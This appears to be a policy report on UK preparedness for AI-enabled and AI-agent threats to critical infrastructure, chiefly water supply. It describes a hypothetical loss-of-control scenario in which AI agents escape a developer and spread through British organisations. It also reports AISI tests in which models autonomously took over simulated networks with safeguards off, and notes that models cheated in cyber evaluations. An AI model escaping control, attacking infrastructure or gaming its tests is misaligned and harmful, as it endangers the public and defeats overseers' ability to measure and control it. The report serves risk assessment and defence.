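The government seems to accept some of this. In the September statement, Narayan announced a new capability for responding to incidents involving AI agents, which shares £115 million with a programme on AI and biological security. The people who build it will have to decide what sort of incident they are preparing for, how large it might be and which other organisations they would need. Their plan will be very like a register scenario, whether or not the government publishes it.

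### What an entry would change in practice

An entry on loss of control would most immediately force the government to choose in advance which department leads the response. Several could plausibly do so. In March 2026 the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy reported a "distinct lack of clarity" over which departments handled which parts of national security. Responsibility for AI is a good example, since DSIT kept the AI risk register in February, but by September the minister for AI was working in both the Cabinet Office and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade.

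The choice matters because, as McGuinness told the Lords committee, departments hold the legal powers and oversee the public bodies that would have to act. Neville-Jones said that MI5 once warned a prime minister that terrorism was likely to increase, and nothing happened, partly because the government had no easy machinery for dealing with it. McCallum's warning about AI could also lead to no action.

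Ed de Minckwitz, a former chief of staff to the deputy prime minister, told the committee that once one department owns a risk, others sometimes stop worrying about it. This would be a serious weakness in a loss of control, which could affect water, policing and hospitals together. Even if the government adds an entry, this is a good reason to keep the present rule that every risk owner must consider AI.

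Officials would then have to write a scenario, which would be difficult. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* divides loss of control into three grades: deviation, bounded and strict. Incidents like those of 2026 would probably be too minor to plan a national response around. If AI systems escaped human control permanently, a local council or a water company might be able to do little, and the register also leaves out highly unlikely extremes.

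The useful scenario lies between the two. For example, AI agents might escape from a developer abroad and get into several British organisations over a week, while the developer struggled to establish where the agents were running. Local planners could use this scenario to ask how long each service would last without its computers, and who would tell them that the separate breakdowns were connected.

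Scoring such a scenario would involve a lot of guesswork, since officials would have only a handful of incidents to draw on and all of Narayan's examples came from testing or development. That calls for a wide margin of error, but it isn't a good reason to leave the scenario out. The register already includes a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen and a nuclear miscalculation between other countries, and officials can't estimate either simply by counting past cases.

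An exercise might be the most valuable result. De Minckwitz took part in Operation Mighty Oak, which rehearsed a national power cut, and found it "extremely illuminating" about where weaknesses would appear first. He wants the government to publish the outcomes of its exercises and a plan to fix the problems they reveal. An exercise in losing control of an AI system would show whether officials knew whom to call at the AI company, how quickly they could get reliable information and what they could do if the company disagreed with them.

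Under present arrangements, they might not hear about the incident in time. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan about the Hugging Face break-in, asking what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether they were adequate (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Narayan's statement three days later did not describe any duty on AI companies to report such incidents. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that voluntary cooperation did not guarantee that companies would disclose incidents, or act when the government's safety assessment differed from their own.

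A register entry would make one department responsible for finding out, before an emergency, whether it could manage without the power to demand a report or order a shutdown. Ministers would still need legislation to get those powers.

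## The view that old equipment and shared suppliers are the larger problem

A criminal, a hostile state and an escaped AI agent would all need a way into a water company's systems. Many security specialists worry less about which of these attacks than about how many ways in there are. In their view, AI mostly makes it easier to exploit weaknesses that organisations should have dealt with years ago, such as missing software updates and equipment too old to protect. Others add that too many organisations depend on the same few suppliers.

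### The NCSC's forecast and its complaint

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is the government body that advises on cyber security and helps to manage serious incidents. It published its annual review, *The State of the Cyber Nation*, on 3 November 2026. According to *NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026), the NCSC thinks it "highly likely" that attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure (CNI) by 2028. British intelligence analysts normally use that phrase for a chance of roughly 80–90%. The headline of the NCSC's announcement, *Cyber chief* (2026), gives the period as "within two years".

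The forecast covers whether such an attack will happen but not how much harm it would do. It would come true if criminals used AI-powered malware to lock a water company's billing records, even if the pumps kept running.

The NCSC also expects China, Russia and other states to use AI routinely in their cyber operations by 2028, and considers China the best placed to use it against critical infrastructure. Its worst case is an advanced AI that can copy itself and carry out attacks on its own (Chapman, *NCSC warns UK will face AI-powered cyber attacks by 2028*, 2026). But most of the forecast concerns familiar attackers. In a chapter of the review, officials expect them to pursue the same goals with more speed, scale and efficiency (NCSC, *The impact of AI on cyber threat*, 2026). Officials think AI is more likely to improve and expand existing techniques than to find new vulnerabilities, according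 to ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026).

Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, put much of the blame on the organisations under attack. Launching the review, he warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months, because attackers can now find and exploit weaknesses that organisations have tolerated for too long. He said the country had got away with "tech on the cheap" for decades, meaning that organisations saved money by delaying upgrades and running systems that were no longer supported. The review makes a similar point about state-linked hackers, who often get in through a flaw that already has a fix (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

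The NCSC wants organisations to invest urgently, starting with basic measures: keeping devices up to date, limiting administrator access and backing up important data. Updates close known security holes. Limits on administrator accounts make it harder for an intruder who gets in anyway to move from one employee's computer to the rest of the network, as the attacker at South Staffordshire Water did. A backup that the intruder cannot reach lets the organisation restore its systems without paying a ransom. A separate NCSC post, *Preparing for a 'vulnerability patch wave'* (2026), tells organisations to get ready for a surge of updates to old software.

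The incident figures give this advice some support. In the year to 31 August 2026, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyber attacks, helped in 337 cases and rated 80 as nationally significant. At large organisations, 88% of incidents began when attackers exploited internet-facing software, sent phishing messages, logged in with genuine accounts or got in through staff remote-access services.

However, those categories are too broad to show how much AI contributed. A phishing email counts as phishing whether or not AI wrote it, and an attacker who uses AI to discover an unknown flaw in a company's website still gets in through internet-facing software. The 88% is good evidence about where to put defences, but it doesn't reliably show what tools the attackers had.

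### More than 200 incidents in a year

In a lecture on 17 June 2026 at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London, Horne had already argued that too many organisations neglect the basics. The NCSC had managed more than 200 incidents affecting CNI and its "supporting ecosystem", which covers suppliers, and believed about 75% of them were linked to states.

Reports of the lecture give different periods for the 200 incidents. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* (2026) gives the year to May 2026, while Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* (2026) gives January to May. RUSI is right, because a press report carried by Newswav quotes Horne as saying "Between June last year and this May". That is 12 months, so the average was about 17 incidents a month, not 40. Computer Weekly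 also attributed all 200 incidents to states, but the 75% share reported by RUSI amounts to 150.

Many of these incidents probably did limited damage. The NCSC rated only 80 incidents of any kind as nationally significant in the year to August, nine months of which overlap with Horne's period. If the two periods were similar, more than half of the infrastructure incidents would have fallen below that level.

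The figures are also a poor guide to the trend. In the previous annual review, the NCSC counted 204 nationally significant incidents out of 429, according to POST, Parliament's science and technology research office. A fall from 204 to 80 would be remarkable, and it is hard to reconcile with Horne's statement earlier in 2026, reported in The Record's *Hostile states behind three-quarters of attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure* (2026), that the NCSC was handling four such incidents a week, or roughly 200 a year. The NCSC may have changed how it classifies incidents. Either way, the totals cannot show that AI has made serious attacks more common.

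Horne was most concerned about what states might be preparing for. Some are getting into infrastructure now, as the Volt Typhoon hackers did, so that they could cause mass disruption in a war. Old equipment that nobody monitors is a good place for them to hide. A ransomware gang, by contrast, has to reveal itself to get paid. The November forecast about ransomware therefore leaves out much of what Horne described in June.

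Horne also wanted organisations to think of cyber security as a "contest" with an opponent rather than a "risk" to manage. Executives ask when they will be done investing in it, and Horne answers "never". This makes it harder to argue that the country only has to clear a backlog of old weaknesses. If a water company replaces its oldest controllers, a determined state will look for another way in, perhaps through a supplier.

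### Why organisations keep old equipment

Legacy technology means outdated systems still in use, often ones whose manufacturer no longer supplies security updates. Michael Brunton-Spall, a deputy director in the Government Cyber Unit, told the Lords National Resilience Committee in April 2026 that it makes up about 28% of the government's own technology. Staff find it very difficult to add basic protections to these systems, and trying to fix them can cause outages.

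Thrift is only part of the explanation. Oliver Neuberger of the consultancy Accenture, who gave evidence at the same session, said that large organisations often accumulate systems as they buy other companies and then spend too little time simplifying them. Updating operational technology (OT) also carries an extra danger. A water company has to be sure that an update won't stop a pump or change a chemical dose, so it may need to test the update on spare equipment and wait for a quiet period before installing it.

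That delay matters because a software update can help attackers as well as defenders. A skilled attacker can compare the old and new versions, work out what changed and write code that exploits the flaw on any machine without the update. An industry comment in Professional Security (2026) argues that AI shortens the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its use, and lets an attacker reach more targets in one campaign. If attackers once needed a month and now need a day, a company that takes two weeks to test an update would once have installed it in time but is now exposed for nearly two weeks.

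Equipment that no longer receives updates, such as the Windows Server 2003 devices at South Staffordshire Water, is in a worse position. A fix for the current version of a program may reveal a flaw in an older version that will never be fixed. The coming wave of updates could therefore make the oldest systems less safe. Their owners have to replace them or disconnect them from other networks.

AI may also have turned some reasonable decisions to keep old equipment into bad ones. A company with an obscure controller at a remote pumping station could once assume that few attackers would bother to study it. If attackers can use an AI system to read the manual and test for flaws with little effort, obscurity offers less protection, and saving money by keeping the controller carries more risk.

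### How one flaw spreads through shared suppliers

A water company could replace every old controller and still lose a service because of a fault at a supplier. Aybars Tuncdogan, a guest contributor to RUSI's *Mass Criticality*, argues that the UK still treats critical infrastructure mainly as utilities and physical assets, and so gives too little attention to the software and cloud companies that many sectors share.

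Tuncdogan's best example happened on 5 December 2025 and involved Cloudflare, a company that many websites use to deliver their pages and block attacks:

1. React, a widely used toolkit for building the parts of a website that people see and click on, turned out to have a critical flaw.
2. Cloudflare rushed out a change to its own systems to protect the websites behind it.
3. That change triggered a hidden bug in Cloudflare's software.
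4. The bug affected about 28% of Cloudflare's traffic.
5. Shopify, Zoom and LinkedIn suffered disruption, although the fault was not in their own systems.

A small shop that sells through Shopify could have lost orders that day even if its owner had never heard of React or Cloudflare. Installing every update and using excellent passwords would have made no difference. The cause was a defensive measure that went wrong, as in the CrowdStrike outage. If AI leads to many more urgent fixes, it could cause more of these outages without any attack.

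Tuncdogan's criticism of the official definition is somewhat overstated. The UK has designated 13 CNI sectors, which include transport and defence as well as water and energy, and the new register covers data centres and widespread technology breakdowns. But a list of sectors groups organisations by what they provide, so it doesn't show which suppliers and software they share. A hospital, a bank and a police force are in different sectors but may all rely on the same company to check their staff's passwords. React is even harder to fit into such a list because it is a toolkit that developers build into other products.

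Some common fixes for old equipment also increase this dependence. Neuberger told the committee that moving to the cloud reduces some risks and concentrates others. A council that replaces an old server with a large cloud provider's service will probably get faster updates and better monitoring, but it will also go offline whenever that provider does, along with many of the organisations it might have asked for help. Chatham House's *The UK must prioritize cybersecurity or be left dangerously exposed* (2025) warns of a "cascading cyber crisis", in which connected attacks spread quickly.

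### AI and old weaknesses as joint causes

AI and neglect can both add to the number of successful attacks, although the NCSC's argument sometimes sounds like a choice between blaming one or the other. Suppose, as an invented example, that attackers make 100 serious attempts a year on a group of companies, and 10% succeed because the target has an unfixed weakness. If AI lets attackers make 400 attempts and the companies change nothing, successful attacks rise from 10 to 40.

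The 30 extra attacks need both causes, so they can't be divided into a share due to AI and a share due to weak security. Without AI, only 10 attacks would succeed. The number would also be 10 if attackers made 400 attempts but the companies had repaired enough weaknesses to cut the success rate to 2.5%. Of these two numbers, the success rate is the one most of the companies can change. This is the strongest point in the NCSC's favour, and it holds even if AI proves to be a very powerful tool for attackers.

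The argument is weaker where the flaw is old but nobody knew about it. Organisations tolerate a weakness only if they know, or should know, that it exists. In late October 2026, governments and companies hurried to install security updates after researchers using AI assistance found two critical flaws in a programming language on which 70% of the world's websites depend, ABC News reported. In theory, an attacker could have used the flaws to control a web server without a password. Even a careful company could not have fixed them before somebody found them.

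Discoveries of this kind are becoming common. Horne said that large technology companies now fix hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs many of the world's servers, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. According to Martin, experts have not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that exploit such flaws. That fits the NCSC's view, since attackers who can still get in through old flaws have little need for new ones. It could also mean that attackers are only starting to use the same tools.

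Brunton-Spall told peers in April that AI accelerated existing capabilities but did not seem to find new ways into well-secured networks. AI models have since become much better at attacking such networks, so his reassurance is out of date. His advice to concentrate on the basics has held up better, because known vulnerabilities are still the easiest to exploit.

### Where the two diagnoses lead to different decisions

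Both sides would install updates and make backups, but they are more likely to disagree about how to spend a limited budget. The government has allocated £60 million to the first phase of Cyber Shield, a national network of AI agents that will initially detect and block attacks. NCSC's *Cyber Shield* (2026) describes it as a programme for detection, analysis and response. This spending makes most sense if the main danger is the speed of AI-enabled attacks, because human staff may react too slowly. Someone who thinks old equipment is the larger problem might think the money would do more good if it paid engineers to replace controllers or disconnect them from the internet.

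A further £70 million will pay for the National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre, which will use AI to look for weaknesses across critical infrastructure and the economy. Both camps can support that, but somebody still has to work out which weaknesses matter and repair them without interrupting a service. In a trial called Project DROMOS, the government used AI to search its own networks and found "hundreds of potential security issues". If organisations are already short of people to do the repairs, a longer list of weaknesses will not make them much safer.

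Replacing equipment at hundreds of pumping stations may also take years, whereas a company can install monitoring software in months. The NCSC expects an AI-powered attack by 2028, so a long replacement programme would leave many sites exposed when it came. Operators would do better to start by separating their oldest equipment from the internet and from office networks, which is quicker than replacing it and also helps against attackers who don't use AI.

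The two diagnoses also imply different laws. If the main problem is AI, governments have good reason to test powerful models before release and limit who can use them. Such limits mostly delay attackers, who can eventually turn to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In Professional Security, Ric Derbyshire of the security company Orange Cyberdefense warns that these models will give many more people abilities that only well-resourced attackers used to have. The delay helps if infrastructure owners use it to make repairs.

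If the main problem is poor technology, ministers should pay more attention to the companies that sell it. The government plans to consult on making technology companies liable for breaches caused by insecure products. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, argued in 2025 that the industry already knew how to build secure products but lacked the commercial incentive. Liability would also help with unknown flaws, which Horne's complaint about "tech on the cheap" doesn't cover, because a software company can look for them before a water company buys its product.

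Dependence on shared suppliers requires other measures, because neither faster updates nor AI defences would have kept Shopify running when Cloudflare failed. Tuncdogan wants officials to map which essential services rely on which digital companies, encourage those services to keep backups on a different system, and rehearse the loss of a major provider. These backups cost money every year, may sit unused for most of it, and give staff a second system to update and protect. A small organisation might therefore be wiser to choose one good provider and practise working without it for a day.

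## Whether AI systems can attack infrastructure, and whether they have

AI models can now break into a well-protected simulated company network without human help. There is much less evidence that attackers have used them to disrupt water, power or other essential services. In August 2026 US agencies warned of AI-generated malware aimed at industrial equipment, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen more AI-assisted attacks since September. But AI may have played no part in the attacks on water systems in at least seven US states in July.

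### How AISI tests hacking skills

Since 2023, the AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked what AI models can do in cyber attacks. Its simpler tests are puzzles in which a model must find and exploit a weakness to retrieve hidden data. No model could solve the expert-level puzzles before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview solved them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Anthropic was concerned about the model's hacking ability, so it initially gave access only to selected organisations to let them secure their software.

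A puzzle tests one skill at a time, whereas a real attack may take dozens of steps across many computers. AISI therefore also tests models on simulated networks called cyber ranges. The model receives a goal and a way to run commands. It runs a command, uses the result to choose the next one, and continues until it reaches the goal or uses up its allowance of tokens, the short chunks of text that models read and write. An early mistake can waste hours of work, so a range also tests whether the model detects that a plan has failed.

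### Claude Mythos Preview in April and May

One range, The Last Ones, imitates a small company's office network. It has about 20 computers and a 32-step route to full control, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

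Another range, Cooling Tower, is more relevant to a water company because it includes operational technology (OT). Mythos Preview failed it in April but got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network, so the failure revealed little about how it would handle industrial equipment. In May, AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that a newer version of the model had finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10, so the ability was not unique to one company.

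These were easy targets in important respects, because the model started inside the network, nobody was defending the network, and there was no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

Some critics thought Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. In June, the research group Epoch AI compiled the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the existing trend in exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. Finding unknown flaws may matter most to a software company, but a water company with old equipment has more reason to worry about exploitation, because the flaws in that equipment may already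 be publicly known.

### Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range

AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the US security company SpecterOps. The NCSC reviewed the range's security design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that, unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has no planted route for an attacker. The models had to gain administrative control of the research section of a fictional company's network, and AISI gave them no hints.

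OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. The slightly older GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and an unrelated technical fault cut short the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every time.

| Results published in 2026 | Model | Range | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones (office network) | 3 of 10 |
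| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower (includes OT) | None |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy (hardened company network) | None |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

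*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the median run for GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Headlines that mention five hours, such as *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), refer to the fastest run, which cost about $50.

Twelve successes in twelve attempts are good evidence that the model can beat this particular network most of the time, and at a price that a small criminal group could easily afford. They don't show that it never fails, because a model with a true success rate of 80% would still succeed twelve times in a row about 7% of the time.

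To get in, the models formed hypotheses about the systems, ran experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. In November the NCSC expected AI mainly to improve existing techniques, but Zero Energy suggests that the best models can already do more than that.

### How much the test conditions helped

The models had several advantages that an attacker might not have. AISI switched off the safeguards that normally make them refuse or limit help with hacking. The network's computers had automated protection, but no security team watched for or responded to intruders. A setup mistake also let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first. They still had no login details, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI compared their position to an attacker's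 after gaining a foothold.

Zorz lists further limits. AISI had turned off one of Windows' built-in protections because it did not work well in the simulation. The computers lacked the latest security updates, and the network was small, with no cloud services or real users. Its size gave an attacker less to search, but also less chance of finding something left unsecured by mistake.

The models were probably also held back by having no internet access and no human expert to help when they got stuck. AISI therefore calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling". It also thinks GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different instructions, so total failure against total success may exaggerate the difference between the models.

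The lack of a security team is the most important limitation, because a team that noticed the intrusion within a few hours could disconnect the affected computers before a typical run finished. An outside test by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' security risks, also suggests that models have improved less at avoiding detection than at breaking in. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives the model an average score of 100% for simulated network attacks and 52% for evasion. The older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94% and 51%. Irregular found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, although it and AISI may have meant different things by "hardened".

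Some British companies, however, are not much better defended than the simulation. The intruder who went unnoticed at South Staffordshire Water for 20 months got in through a scam email, an ordinary way to gain the kind of foothold that AISI gave the models by mistake. Missing security updates are also common in real organisations. Companies with good security teams can take some comfort from the test's limits, but others should probably assume that the result applies to them.

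The skills seem to carry over to real systems. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems outside the tests during security evaluations in the summer of 2026, mostly by basic methods.

Models can also pass a test in ways its designers did not intend. In July AISI reported that it had found cheating in all its evaluations of cyber capabilities. Cheating can make a score misleading if the shortcut exists only in the test, but an attacker who gets into a real company by an unexpected route has still succeeded.

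### How soon attackers could have similar models

OpenAI's safeguards should make GPT-6.2 Astra much less useful to an ordinary criminal than it was in AISI's test. According to Thesis9, OpenAI told The Guardian that it had tightened the safeguards before launch and added checks on people who want broader access for security work.

Open-weight models are harder to restrict because users can run them on their own computers and try to remove the safeguards. In the summer, AISI found that two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

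OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. If the four-to-seven-month gap still applies, people could download a model with similar hacking skills between about March and June 2027. The estimate is rough because open-weight models might match the best closed ones on short tasks but still fall behind on attacks that take 15 hours. Infrastructure owners can still reasonably plan around those dates, which are well before most of them could replace their old equipment.

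### From an office network to a water plant

Despite its name, Zero Energy simulates the IT network of a company doing commercial research. An attacker who controlled a similar network at a water company would usually still have to get from there into the OT and then make the equipment stop the pumps.

Cooling Tower is better evidence about that kind of attack, and its success rate was 30% in May. If the attempts were independent and nobody noticed the failures, an attacker who tried ten times would have about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. At a real plant, the first failed attempt might alert the operator, so monitoring matters even more when attackers can try again with little effort.

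The May result came from an older model. The difficulty in April was with the IT sections, where models have since improved a great deal, so a current model would probably do better on Cooling Tower. But a simulation cannot reproduce everything about a real plant, such as an engineer who hears a pump stop and switches it to manual. AISI's result shows that a model can reach its goal in a simulated industrial network, but not how long a town would be without water afterwards.

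Real attackers may also have an easier route than the one in AISI's tests, because some industrial controllers are connected directly to the internet and can be reached without going through an office network. The December 2023 attack in Ireland, which left people without water for days, came well before any of these models. Poorly protected plants were therefore already vulnerable, and the newest models probably affect how many people could attack them more than whether an attack is possible.

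### The attacks on US water systems

On 7 April 2026, the US environment regulator (EPA, 2026), the FBI and two other agencies warned that attackers affiliated with Iran were exploiting OT at American drinking water and wastewater systems and had disrupted some of it. Organisations in several sectors reported wiped equipment settings, tampering with sensors and disruption to operators' screens, and some lost money.

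The attacks in July drew much more attention. *July 2026 Water System Cyber Incidents* (2026), by the Congressional Research Service, which briefs the US Congress, refers to reports from at least seven states. In Minnesota alone, attackers hit the OT of 30 community water systems, according to TechRadar's *Hackers are using “evolved” capabilities in AI-generated malware*. Neither source gives a national total of affected systems or describes customers losing water, so the number of systems attacked doesn't show how many places lost their supply.

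Iran, which was at war with the United States, was suspected of involvement. TechRadar reports signs of Iranian involvement in the Minnesota attack, and *What we know so far about the hacking campaign* (Jones, 2026) says groups linked to Iran are suspected of carrying out the wider series.

The evidence that AI was involved is much weaker. The Congressional Research Service does not mention AI in its account of the July attacks, and neither does EPA in its April warning. TechRadar discusses Minnesota in an article about AI-generated malware, but does not report that the attackers there used any. These sources do not show that AI contributed to the July attacks, but they cannot rule it out, since the Congressional Research Service document is mainly about water law and the EPA warning is a short press notice.

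Many small water systems use the same few makes of controller, so a group that learns to attack one can attack others in the same way, as the group behind the Irish attack did. AI could speed up that work, but attackers don't need it to reach many targets, so hitting 30 systems at once doesn't show that they used it.

### Why the American experience only partly applies to Britain

The United States has nearly 49,500 community water systems, and 81% of them serve no more than 3,300 people each. Federal law does not require these small systems to do the risk assessments it requires of larger ones, and they often cannot afford security specialists. According to the Congressional Research Service, they are not generally connected to one another, so an attack on one normally affects a single community.

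A few large companies supply most people's water in Britain. They can afford specialists and have many more sites to use if one fails, but one successful attack could affect far more customers. The American attacks are therefore better evidence that hostile groups want to disrupt water supplies, and can reach the equipment, than of how much damage they would do in Britain.

Large water systems can have weak security too. In 2024 the EPA's internal watchdog examined 1,062 American water systems that each served at least 50,000 people. It found critical or high-risk weaknesses at 97 of them, which together served about 26.6 million people. Systems this large are closer in size to a British water company than the typical small American system is.

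### The warning about AI-generated malware

The August reports of AI-generated malware come from a joint advisory by the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and other federal agencies, which TechRadar quoted on 20 August. The agencies warned of "an active threat", with attackers targeting a range of Siemens controllers used in energy, water and agriculture.

They said AI-generated code was "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to make working attack tools. This matters particularly for industrial equipment, because writing malicious code for a controller has usually required knowledge that most criminals lack. If a model can supply that knowledge, more groups can attempt an attack.

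The agencies can examine malicious code and talk to victims, so their judgement deserves considerable weight. But TechRadar does not quote any explanation of how the agencies identified the use of AI or how much of the work it did. Their phrase "AI-assisted development" could reasonably cover both asking a model to tidy up a working program and having it write the whole thing, but only the latter would give a beginner much new ability.

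The amount of damage is also unclear. TechRadar's headline refers to attacks "at an unprecedented scale", but the article gives no number of victims for this campaign. The agencies say equipment damage and safety incidents "could" follow, and the article identifies no plant that the malware stopped. The report is therefore good evidence that attackers have used AI against infrastructure, but weak evidence that AI has caused a serious loss of service.

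TechRadar reports that the attackers in the August campaign are unknown. US officials had warned shortly before the Minnesota attack that Siemens controllers were among those under attack, but similar targets are not enough to show that the same people were responsible for July's attacks and the August campaign.

Siemens controllers are common in Europe too, so British operators have reason to act on the advisory. It mainly advises operators to keep controllers off the open internet and install updates promptly, which they can do without knowing whether a person or an AI model wrote the malware.

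### What the NCSC has seen since September

On 22 September 2026 Martin reported that software makers had been issuing security fixes at record rates since June, but that attacks had not risen comparably. Two months later, Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, and that organisations in several sectors had reported incidents.

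The attackers were using AI agents with software originally designed for security testing. The agents ran on cheap open models or on commercial models accessed through illegal resellers. One of these tools was reportedly used in a breach at the European Commission. The NCSC thought AI was helping attackers work faster, more persistently, on a larger scale and at lower cost. But it found that the attackers were relying on familiar weaknesses, and that their tools could do nothing a typical attacker couldn't already do.

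A week later, on 1 December, the NCSC responded to the Zero Energy results with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The two statements are compatible, because the November one described the tools criminals were using, while the December one responded to the best models available, with their safeguards off. If open-weight models continue to catch up, criminals' tools will start to resemble the models AISI tested.

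AI-assisted attacks have increased, but the total number of attacks may not have. Criminals who used to work by hand may have switched to AI agents and attacked the same number of organisations. So far, there is better evidence for the National Risk Register's warning that AI makes attacks faster and easier than for the idea that it has made them more common.

The NCSC's findings are still indirect evidence about British water companies. A rise across several sectors makes an AI-assisted attempt on a water company more likely, but most attempts would probably begin in office IT, as the known British incidents did.

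### Evidence that would settle the dispute

The most useful new test would put a current model in a simulated water plant with a security team trying to stop it. AISI said in May that it was adding active defences to its ranges. It also plans to run the next version of Zero Energy from two starting points, one outside the network and one with existing access to it, to measure breaking in separately from moving around inside. If models kept succeeding from outside against a security team, it would be hard to argue that the December result depended on easy conditions.

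That test would still not measure how much AI helps a human attacker, which Zorz notes AISI did not attempt to measure in December. Researchers could measure this by giving the same industrial range to two groups of people with ordinary IT skills and letting only one group use AI. If the group with AI did much better, that would support the US agencies' claim about expertise. If both groups failed, specialist knowledge would still be a barrier.

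Investigators of a past attack would need to show which parts of the work a model did. An AI company's records could be strong evidence if they contained the same code found at a water plant. But an attacker who runs an open-weight model on a private computer leaves no such records, so some cases will probably remain unresolved. For the same reason, it may be hard to judge whether the NCSC was right to forecast an AI-powered ransomware attack on infrastructure by 2028.

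The NCSC could help by publishing, every few months, how many incidents it investigated in each sector, how many involved AI and how many interrupted a service. If the AI-assisted share rose while the total stayed flat, attackers would mostly be using AI in place of other tools. The case that AI was making infrastructure attacks worse would be much stronger if the total also rose and more of the incidents stopped pumps or closed control rooms.

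## Whether the register's scores fit the evidence

Officials rate the impact of a general failure of water infrastructure as catastrophic. Infosecurity Magazine reports that a cyber attack on a water company is rated moderate, two levels lower. Both have a likelihood of 5–25%. The two impact scores are consistent only if officials expect the attack to cut off water to fewer people, less completely, or for less time.

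### Why an attack might do less harm than a general failure

The number of people affected does not obviously explain the gap. The Cabinet Office's *Water infrastructure failure or loss of drinking water* describes the 2023 version of the general scenario, in which one or more treatment works fail in a single region and little water can be brought in from other works. The cyber scenario sounds larger, if anything, because it involves a whole water company, which may run many treatment works. Officials may have enlarged the general scenario since 2023, but their guide to the 2026 register does not give the number of people it would affect.

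A better explanation is that people may lose less of their water supply in a cyber attack. In the 2023 scenario, the piped supply suddenly stops or becomes unsafe to drink even after boiling, whereas staff may be able to keep some water flowing by hand after a cyber attack.

The length of the outage matters too. In July 2026 attackers interfered with a pump at a treatment plant in Braham, Minnesota, a city of about 1,800 people. Public works crews isolated the system, restored a backup and had the plant running again in around 90 minutes, according to *America's Water Systems Are Under Attack. We Are Not Ready* (Noyes, 2026).

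Braham had one small plant and a backup that worked. If a British company had 400 affected sites and each needed the same 90 minutes, the work would take 600 hours, which 20 crews could finish in 30 hours each, plus travel. The register's recovery time of several months must therefore either be based on something much worse, such as ruined controllers, unusable backups or an intruder who is still in the network, or include rebuilding the computers after the water supply is restored. Neither the guide nor Infosecurity Magazine's summary gives the number of days customers would go without water, which is the figure a hospital or a council would most need.

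Both scenarios also depend on outside help. The Cabinet Office's 2023 entry assumes that companies will provide alternative water within 24 hours, partly by borrowing from one another. That is reasonable after a burst main, but would be much less so if attackers hit several companies in the same week, because each would want to keep its own tankers. The July attacks in America show that attackers could realistically hit many systems at once. An attack on three British companies could warrant a far higher impact score than an attack on one.

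### How averaging can hide a severe scenario

The moderate score is probably an average across many targets besides water. The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025) lists eight entries for cyber attacks in its contents pages, with targets from gas and electricity to a retail bank, but its chart has only one point for cyber attacks.

Averaging is a particular problem on this scale because each step up in impact means roughly ten times the economic cost. Suppose an attack on one target would cost £20 million, which scores 2, and an attack on another would cost £20 billion, which scores 5. The average score is 3.5, which corresponds to about £600 million, but the average cost is about £10 billion. A reader who saw only the grouped point would greatly underestimate the danger to the second target, which could be water.

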